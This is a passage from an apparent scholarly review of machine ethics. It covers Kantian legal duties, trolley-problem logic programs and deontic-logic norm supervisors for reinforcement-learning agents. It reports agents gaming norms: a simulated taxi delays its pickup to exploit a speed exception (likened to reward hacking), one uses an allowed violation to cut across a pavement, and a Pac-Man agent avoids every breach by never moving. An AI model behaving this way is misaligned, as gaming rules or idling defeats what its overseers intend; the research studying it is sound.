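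The other problem is detecting the unfairness. The contract requires the agreed wage and no rule requires anything else, so an answer set program produces a single answer and no warning. A programmer can add a warning for high inflation, because Kant has already described that case, but not for every kind of unfairness that nobody has anticipated.

Kant's exception suggests how a machine might deal with the cases it does detect. A program that runs a government's payroll could pass the claim to an official with the authority to pay it from public money. A program that assists a judge in a dispute between two private parties could not award the money on its own, because only the employer can make that concession.

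### Driver and Footbridge

Philippa Foot introduced the case of the runaway trolley in a 1967 article. The driver must either kill five people or turn onto a side track and kill one. In 1976, Judith Thomson added the case of an onlooker on a footbridge who could save the five by pushing a large man into the trolley's path. Wright cites experiments in which about 90% of people would turn the trolley but about 90% would not push the man. The trolley problem is how to justify both reactions, since each act would kill one person to save five.

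Foot answered with two rules. Negative duties, such as the duty not to kill, outweigh positive duties, such as the duty to give aid. If duties of the same kind conflict, one should do the least injury. The driver faces two negative duties, so she should turn and kill one person instead of five. The onlooker has a negative duty not to kill the large man and only a positive duty to help the others, so he must not push.

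Wright thinks this view is roughly correct but that it doesn't explain why negative duties should take precedence. She appeals to the priority of right to explain it. Public law already forbids killing the large man to help others, whereas the onlooker's duty to help the five is ethical, so he must respect the law even if he thinks pushing would be better. The driver's duty to drive safely, by contrast, is legal. Both of the driver's duties are therefore duties of right, and the priority of right cannot determine which takes precedence.

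This explanation works only if the duty to help is merely ethical. Suppose a lifeguard can reach five drowning swimmers in time only by driving her boat over a sixth. Her job gives her a legal duty to rescue, so she too has two conflicting duties of right, yet hardly anyone would say that she may run the sixth swimmer over. Wright could reply that any legitimate legal system includes a right not to be killed for other people's benefit. That seems the better argument, but it relies on the content of a particular right rather than on the distinction between law and ethics.

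The thesis also criticises an earlier program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, which applied the doctrine of double effect to trolley cases. This doctrine can permit harm as a foreseen side effect but never as an intended means. Wright objects that the doctrine is a disputed ethical principle, and that Pereira and Saptawijaya got the verdicts they wanted through how they encoded each case. They also reported one variant as "impermissible" although 48% of the people surveyed had judged it permissible.

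Wright's own programs have a similar weakness. For Driver, she enters the fact `kill(maintain)`, which means that staying on course is a killing, but for Footbridge she enters no corresponding fact about letting the five die. This classification is the main point in dispute between the cases, and the solver never has to derive it.

The output for Driver is also less useful to a court than it looks, because all three answer sets forbid staying on course. That prohibition could be lifted only if staying on course counted as an act, which requires a fact recording the driver's prior duty. The printed program omits this fact.

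One answer set also forbids turning, so the driver must do neither, although she has to do one or the other. The solver accepts this because its constraint excludes only a duty to do and not to do the same act. A programmer could exclude that outcome with one more line:

```
:- ob(-kill(turn)), ob(-kill(maintain)).
```

### Does the driver face a conflict at all?

Another Kantian reading denies that she does. In a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which also contains Wright's chapter, Elke Elisabeth Schmidt argues that Kant would forbid turning the trolley. She relies on Kant's distinction between narrow duties, which leave no latitude, and wide duties, which leave some choice about when and how to fulfil them. Not killing an innocent person is a narrow duty, but saving people is a wide one. Since a wide duty does not require any particular rescue,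 the narrow duty takes precedence here, and the driver must spare the one person on the side track. This fits Kant's claim that duties cannot collide.

The obvious objection is that the driver kills the five if she stays on course. Schmidt compares her to a careful motorist who hits a boy who suddenly cycles into the road. The boy dies, but the motorist has not killed him in the morally relevant sense, because the motorist could not have avoided hitting him. The trolley driver could physically turn, but Schmidt argues that she has no permissible alternative, so she doesn't kill the five in that sense either.

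This argument assumes that turning is the forbidden option. Someone could instead start with the driver's duty to steer away from people in front of her. Staying on course would then be forbidden, and turning would be her only permissible option. By the same reasoning, she would not kill the one person in the morally relevant sense. Schmidt therefore needs an independent reason to start with the prohibition on turning. Schmidt has one if actively redirecting a danger differs morally from letting it continue, but Wright denies that this difference excuses a driver.

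Schmidt also rejects Foot's rule about numbers. On her reading of Kant, each person has a dignity that nobody can add up or trade against someone else's. If a boat can reach either five people in distress or ten, its captain may save the ten but has no duty to prefer them. A Kantian programmer therefore must not make a car steer around a group of people if it will then hit a smaller group or a single person. Schmidt presents this as Kant's position without claiming it is correct.

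A machine could follow her rule more easily than most other rules, because it would not need to count lives or compare people. But it would need a definition of staying on course. A trolley stays on its track unless someone throws a switch, whereas a car's software chooses a steering angle many times a second. On a bend, keeping the wheel straight would take the car off the road. Someone has to specify which path counts as the car's existing course, perhaps by requiring it to brake in its lane, and this choice may decide who lives.

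### An argument without an end

Suppose Wright is right that the driver has conflicting legal duties. It then seems natural to ask which choice the state may punish. Kant allows force that hinders a hindrance to freedom, and this justifies self-defence, in which the victim stops an attacker's wrong. Wright shows what happens if one applies the same idea to the trolley:

1. Turning kills one person, but it prevents the wrong of killing five, so it seems rightful.
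2. Staying on course prevents the killing that turning would involve, so turning now seems wrongful.
3. Turning prevents the deaths that this second act of prevention would cause, so turning seems rightful again.

Each further step reverses the verdict. Punishing the driver leads to the same problem, because a penalty that corrects one wrong arguably creates another. This regress is why she holds that enforcement is both rightful and wrongful, and that nobody can determine whether it is right.

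These are two different conclusions. If enforcement is both, the contradiction extends to the prescriptive level, where Wright allows none. It is better to conclude only that the argument does not establish an answer.

The regress also depends on a doubtful first step. Self-defence uses force against someone who is doing wrong. The person on the side track isn't interfering with anybody's freedom, so killing him doesn't stop him from doing wrong, even if it saves five others. Wright's objection to arbitrary force avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on who is doing wrong.

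She distinguishes the driver's dilemma from necessity, where someone kills an innocent person to save his own life. Kant's example is a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank. The killing is wrong, but no threat of punishment could deter him, because he would drown at once if he obeyed the law. The driver is not in danger, so a penalty could influence the driver's choice.

*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* adds that machines that are not real persons cannot claim self-defence or necessity. A manufacturer cannot use the shipwrecked man's excuse either, because its engineers choose the car's instructions at their desks, with time to consider the penalties.

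### What to do before anyone has ruled

The driver cannot wait for a court. Wright's thesis denies her any right to choose who dies. It calls a unilateral choice lawless and would let the people wronged by it hold her responsible. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) lets her choose as she wishes. The 2022 chapter applies a "fallback ethical principle" of minimising rights violations, so she should turn the trolley.

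A program could implement only the third without further instructions. If every choice is lawless, the machine has no basis for selecting one, and it can't avoid choosing because staying on course is also a choice. If it may do as it wishes, someone must decide which choice it will favor. In practice that would be the manufacturer, and one company's preference would then govern thousands of cars. This makes the 2019 answer more worrying for machines than for human drivers.

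Minimising violations gives a result when the choice is between five deaths and one, but not when each option kills one person. It also does not rank different kinds of violation, as when a debtor can repay only some of his creditors, or a person must either lie about something serious or break an important promise. The thesis uses such cases to show that minimising harm cannot settle every dilemma.

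The 2022 chapter also casts doubt on its own fallback principle. Justice normally forbids violating one person's rights for a greater good, so it isn't obvious why preventing more violations should be an exception. The person on the side track can still complain that the driver wronged him. And if a programmer installs the principle, the machine acts on a private ethical view, which rightful machines were supposed to avoid.

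The thesis suggests that a machine's behaviour should "degrade gracefully" when the law does not settle a case, and that a separate ethical control system might then take over. This is reasonable engineering, since a car still needs some instruction. But a fallback does not make the machine's choice lawful. The best solution is for a legislature to adopt the fallback in advance, which would make it part of the public law.

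### Asking the public

One could look for an acceptable fallback by asking people. Edmond Awad and colleagues did something like this in *The Moral Machine experiment* (*Nature*, 2018). Visitors to a website saw pairs of pictures of a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose which people or animals should die. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories, and estimated how much each factor affected the choice.

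The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. These preferences varied by region. For example, the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries than elsewhere. Respondents in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. Respondents chose to take part and were disproportionately young, male and college-educated, so the results do not represent any country's population.

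Wright finds the results at best irrelevant to what a car should do. She thinks preferences such as saving more people are mostly banal, and that preferences about status, sex or body shape are incompatible with people's moral equality. She adds that these are average preferences, other things being equal, not absolute rankings.

Her criticism is persuasive against a manufacturer that programs cars to follow the survey, but less persuasive against a legislature that consults it. Whether a pedestrian crossed legally is a question of right, and lawmakers might want to know how people think a pedestrian's fault should affect their protection. The survey cannot authorise a rule, but a parliament may consider public opinion and then enact a rule that respects equality.

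### Rules that differ by jurisdiction

*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* gives an example of how existing law might settle such a case. Five people are illegally crossing an interstate highway, and a self-driving car cannot stop in time. It can either hit them or swerve and kill a motorcyclist in the next lane. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for the deaths regardless of fault. One death costs less than five, so it programs the car to swerve. Under contributory negligence, the five cannot recover damages because they were at fault, so the manufacturer programs the car to stay in its lane and kill them.

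Wright considers each rule rightfully enforceable in its own state, even though different people die under each. But each rule governs compensation, not whom a driver should spare. It determines what each outcome would cost the manufacturer, which then chooses the cheaper one. A legislature might have barred the five from suing because it thought careless people should bear their own losses, without deciding that a car should run them over.

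Germany's Road Traffic Act addresses the choice directly. Since 2021, it has required autonomous vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. A programmer can implement this rule, and it excludes the preferences about age and status found in the survey. But it does not expressly settle whether five lives count for more than one.

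The German parliament may not be entirely free to fill that gap. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would violate the passengers' dignity. Lawyers can dispute whether the same reasoning covers a car that swerves, since no official would be ordering the death of particular people. If it does, parliament could not require the car to hit the motorcyclist to save the five.

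## Machines that have been given explicit norms

A deontic logic can set out what the law requires of a car, but it does not make the car comply. Wright treats compliance as a separate engineering problem, which symbolic programming, machine learning or a mixture of the two might solve.

Researchers have tried all of these, mostly in games and simulations. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) ran into both conflicting norms and the paradoxes of deontic logic while training a Pac-Man agent not to eat ghosts. Maranhão and colleagues later complained in their preface that people who want to build ethical machines had overlooked both problems, though Neufeld was an exception.

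### Pac-Man under supervision

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In 2021 Neufeld and three colleagues attached a "normative supervisor" to such an agent. At each move it works as follows:

1. Software translates what the agent observes, such as a ghost nearby, into facts.
2. It adds the norms as rules in defeasible deontic logic, with a constraint that the agent can take only one action at a time.
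3. A theorem prover works out which actions the norms forbid.
4. The agent picks the action it values most among the rest. If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor offers those that break the least.

The 2022 experiments used a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost on a 5-by-3 grid. When Pac-Man eats a special pellet, the ghost turns blue and Pac-Man can eat it for 200 extra points. The norms indirectly prohibit eating the blue ghost. Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. Statutes often use chains of definitions like this.

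Neufeld also used the supervisor to train the agent. During training, the agent received a penalty whenever the prover derived that its action was forbidden, and it learned to predict penalties separately from points. One version put avoiding penalties strictly ahead of earning points, and another combined the two in a weighted sum. On the small grid, both versions learned the same behaviour. The results come from 1,000 test games.

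| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| Supervisor during play only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norms in training only | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |

The supervisor on its own prevented every violation but made the agent play very badly, because it steps in only when a violation is one move away. Neufeld compares the supervised agent to a car that reaches the gate of a private estate before learning that it may not cross, and has to turn back. An agent trained on the norms plans a lawful route from the start, but it still broke the prohibition 142 times.

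In a larger maze with two ghosts, Pac-Man sometimes gets trapped between them and has to eat one. There were 43 violations per 1,000 games with the supervisor alone, 34 with training alone, and 21 with both. The agent that put avoiding penalties strictly first never left its starting position, so it committed no violations.

A machine can meet every duty to refrain from acting by standing still, provided that standing still harms nobody. But many legal duties require action. A driver has to stop after an accident, and a court has to decide the case in front of it.

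Another test added an explicit permission to eat the blue ghost. On the small grid, the agent went back to eating 851 ghosts. In the larger maze, which had one blue ghost and one orange ghost, the trained agent ignored the permission. The prover had handled the exception correctly, but the agent's inputs counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour. With separate inputs for each colour, the agent ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones per 1,000 games.

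### What the penalty leaves out

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which strategies count as fully compliant. Multiplying every penalty by ten leaves their order unchanged. But if the agent adds penalties and points together, someone still has to choose a large enough penalty weight, or the agent will break norms to gain points.

Every breach also carries the same penalty, which causes problems for duties that arise when another duty is breached. Suppose a car must brake at a crossing and, if it does not brake, must sound its horn. Its only other option is to drive on silently. Since the car can take only one action, the duty to brake forbids both sounding the horn and driving on silently. That strict prohibition defeats the duty to sound the horn, so the car has no reason to warn people rather than drive on silently. Neufeld reports that this problem is unsolved.

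When two norms conflict and one outranks the other, the agent incurs no penalty for breaking the weaker one. This seems right for a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital, but wrong for an agent that got itself into the conflict. Neufeld leaves open how to tell these cases apart.

The case of the minor who kills reveals a worse gap. When the two statutes are unranked, the prover establishes no duty either way, so neither choice is penalized and the program does whatever earns more reward. If its designers reward it for closing cases quickly, it could decide whether to send the girl to prison based on which choice requires less paperwork. A rightful machine would need a further result, "unresolved", that makes it stop and refer the case.

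### Waiting for the exception

Alcaraz's doctoral thesis from Luxembourg, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), builds on this work. Its main criticism of the 2021 supervisor is that a lawful step now can make a later violation unavoidable, and an agent that never learned to predict violations can't foresee this.

In the new design, each stakeholder, such as a manufacturer or the police, has an adviser that argues for and against applying a norm in the current situation. A judging component uses these arguments to decide whether the norm applies, and reports violations to the learning agent. Alcaraz tested this on a simulated taxi with two stakeholders and three norms. After two million learning steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop, the taxi scored 77 out of a possible 79 in one version of the task. In another, it reached the maximum score of 140.5 without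 violating any norms.

In the second task, the taxi delayed fetching its passenger until evening, when the norms allowed it to drive fast. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it with reward hacking, in which a machine scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

It is hard to see what is wrong with the taxi's conduct on Kant's account of right, because duties of right concern outward acts and the taxi drove fast only when it was allowed to. People also plan around rules, for example by shopping after six because parking is free then. The case seems different if the machine creates the exception itself, as when the law lets a car speed if a passenger is dying and the car delays his treatment until he is. Alcaraz allows for this difference by separating cases in which the agent defeats the norm from cases in which something else does. A legislature could write the difference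 into law by denying an exception to anyone who deliberately creates the conditions for it.

One version of the taxi was allowed one violation, which it used to cut across a pavement for a higher reward. This allowance, though engineers may find it convenient, amounts to a licence to break the law once, which only a public authority could grant.

Makarova and Abbas take a more formal approach in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025). They state the agent's duties in a "sees to it that" logic for uncertain environments and improve its strategy within those limits. Their method does not yet handle conflicts between norms. Alcaraz also doubts that it can scale, because the agent has to store where each action leads from each state.

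### Rules of the road

These logics are most likely to reach the public through traffic law, because United Nations regulations require manufacturers to show that an automated car complies with local traffic rules. The computer scientist Hanif Bhuiyan, with Governatori and others, encoded Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic. According to *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), they simulated overtaking scenarios and checked whether the system correctly identified when overtaking was safe. In their fullest evaluation, they ran 40 experiments on eight traffic scenarios and called the results promising. Eight scenarios is a small sample, and researchers who choose their own scenarios may miss situations they didn't anticipate.

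The wording of the law causes more difficulty than the logic. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2022) point to phrases in the Queensland rules, such as "clear view" and "safely overtake", that a vehicle can hardly follow without further interpretation. Somebody has to turn "clear view" into a distance, say 200 metres, and that figure, which no legislature chose, then determines when thousands of cars pull out to overtake.

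Lukas Westhofen and four colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tried to formalise part of Germany's road traffic law, in a paper in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer 2023). They call the central difficulty the "congruence problem", which is whether the machine's version of a rule means the same as the rule does in law. A theorem prover can't settle this, because only the machine's version is written in symbols.

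If lawyers can read the encoded rules, they can object to details such as the "200 metres" in a traffic rule. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) uses Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can convert into a logic program. The aim is to let people question an automated vehicle on the same grounds as a human driver.

In *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic*, Chan, Li and colleagues write obligations that can distinguish the person in charge of an event from the person who carries it out. For example, the law may still hold the driver responsible if a passenger unfastens a child's seat belt. Most of these systems can't make this distinction.

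### Testing a code before a machine uses it

LogiKEy, a framework by Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre, does not steer a machine. It lets someone write a deontic logic, a set of laws and a particular case in one very expressive language, and then ask existing theorem provers what follows. In *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, they try it on European data protection law:

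- A company must process personal data lawfully.
- It must erase data that it has processed unlawfully.
- Under an agreement with the customer, it must keep data that it has processed lawfully.
- It has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

In standard deontic logic these statements contradict one another. The prover found the contradiction within milliseconds, then derived that the company must erase the data, must keep the data, and must kill Mary, whom the researchers had added to test for absurd results. When they encoded the rules as conditional obligations in Åqvist's system E, which ranks possible worlds, the contradiction disappeared and the duty to kill Mary no longer followed.

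System E still depends on the user to include the relevant facts in the condition. Given only that the law protects Peter's data, it yields a duty to keep the data, because in the best worlds where the law protects them, the company has processed them lawfully. The duty to erase appears only when the user adds that the processing was unlawful. A company whose software left out that fact would get the wrong answer without any warning.

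For checking consistency, this kind of test has an advantage over a supervisor that works during operation, because it can find a conflict before anyone suffers from it. It would find the conflict between the two statutes on the young killer as soon as someone entered a case in which a minor had killed. It can't find conflicts in cases that nobody has described, and the tools can't handle every logic. One student's experiments with a logic of agency over time stalled because that logic needs infinite models and the software searches only finite ones.

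Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, use a richer language, the deontic cognitive event calculus. Its formulas can express what an agent knows, believes or intends at a given time, and each obligation specifies the agent, the time and the circumstances. In 2017 they used it to formalise the doctrine of double effect. Their prover allowed an agent to divert a runaway trolley but not to stop it by pushing someone in front of it.

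The doctrine of double effect depends on intentions, so a logic that cannot represent them could not state it. Criminal law also needs them, since the killer's intention distinguishes murder from an accident. Wright's programs treat malice as a given fact, whereas the event calculus could represent the evidence for it. But her objection to earlier programs based on double effect still applies, and the programmer also supplies the numbers that rate how good or bad each outcome is.

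### Language models as translators

In the systems above, people write the rules by hand, which is slow and expensive. Language models might do some of this work. Tax law has served as a test since 2020, when Nils Holzenberger, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme published invented cases under sections of the American tax code. Their handwritten logic program was designed to solve all the cases, while the language models of the time did poorly.

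In a 2025 paper on trustworthy financial reasoning, William Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme combined the two approaches. A language model translated each taxpayer's circumstances into logical form, and a solver calculated the tax. Results improved greatly when the researchers also had the statutes translated in advance and gave the model similar worked cases to follow. Using real penalties for tax errors, they estimated that the system would cost much less than Americans now spend on filing. A solver therefore helps, at least where the answer is a sum of money that someone can check.

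It helps less with the translation itself. A model could easily write the statute on minors as m → ¬Op instead of m → O¬p, a mistake that even Wright made, and a solver will run either version without reporting an error.

A model might also add an exception for minors to the homicide statute, because many real codes treat children differently. The output would look tidy, but the exception would have removed the conflict before any judge saw it. Some methods hide conflicts by design. In the volume by Borges and colleagues, Ha-Thanh Nguyen and six co-authors turn inheritance law into a tree of yes-or-no questions, in which a rule's position determines its priority. Lawyers find such trees easy to read, but the person who draws the tree also decides which rules take priority.

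### Instructions in ordinary prose

Developers of general-purpose AI agents mostly give them norms in ordinary language. They write a long document describing how the model should behave and use it to train the model. OpenAI's Model Spec, in the versions published in 2025, arranges instructions in a "chain of command". OpenAI's own rules take priority over those of the businesses that build on its models, and those take priority over the user's. At the same level, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one. These rules resemble the legal maxims that a higher law prevails over a lower one and a later law over an earlier one. One of the top-level rules prohibits the assistant from engaging in illegal activity.

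Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment. It describes priorities for the model to weigh together and adds a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as never helping with an attack using biological weapons. These prohibitions restrict only the model's own actions, so it can always comply with all of them by refusing, just as Pac-Man could avoid every violation by staying put. They are therefore consistent in every possible situation. This approach suits a model asked for a weapon design, but a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour has no equivalent option, because it can hit someone by doing nothing.

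Anyone can read these documents and look for conflicts in them, which is an advantage over a table of learned numbers. But the text doesn't prove how the trained model will behave, and testers can only sample its behavior. The documents also come from companies, which on Wright's view have no authority to settle disputes about rights.

### Law-following AI

In their 2025 article *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter use public law itself as the standard for AI agents. They worry about agents that would commit crimes for their principals and, unlike human accomplices, would not fear prison. They argue that in high-stakes settings such as government, designers should make agents refuse illegal orders and comply strictly with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They also argue that the law should impose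 duties directly on the agents, even if it does not treat them as persons.

They also think that much of the earlier scholarship relies on the outdated assumption that somebody has to translate the law into code first. Current models can read statutes and reason about them in ordinary language. If that is right, there is much less practical reason to write traffic rules in defeasible logic, and vague phrases such as "clear view" may be easier to apply.

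The ability to interpret statutes helps less when they conflict. Even a model that can interpret the two statutes on the young killer as well as any lawyer lacks the authority to choose between them, so a law-following agent needs an instruction to refer such conflicts to someone with that authority.

The proposal also lacks Wright's requirement that the law be legitimate. An agent that simply follows the law would turn commoners away under the caste law, unless a higher constitution forbade it. Another objection is that legal systems rely on some disobedience. Courts have struck down unjust laws because someone broke them and fought the charge, and perfectly obedient agents would never create such a case. Limiting the duty to core constitutional and criminal law weakens this objection but does not remove it, since some unjust laws are criminal laws.

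### Which tests of justice apply

The arrangements differ in what an outsider can check.

| Arrangement | Consistent norms | A definite ruling from an authority | Rights owed to particular people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor or norm-based training | The prover can check each situation as it arises | Only if the ranking of norms comes from law; otherwise reward decides | Not recorded |
| Traffic rules in defeasible logic | Likewise | Likewise | Some record who is responsible |
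| Event calculus | A prover can check the encoded cases | Only if the encoded principles come from law | Names who has the duty, not who may claim it |
| LogiKEy | The most thorough check, before use | Reports conflicts and leaves the decision to people | Possible, if the user picks a logic that expresses them |
| Written specification | Readers can search for conflicts but cannot prove there are none | The developer's ranking decides | Only in prose |
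| Law-following AI | As consistent as the law it follows | Only if the agent refers conflicts to an authority | As in the law itself |

None of these systems tests for equal freedom or possible consent. LogiKEy can work out what follows from a theory of equal freedom, but someone has to supply the theory.

It is easier to test whether a machine applies its rules fairly than whether a human official does. A tester can give the same program a thousand cases that differ only in the defendant's name and count how often the outcome changes. Nobody can do that with a judge, who would soon notice the repetition.
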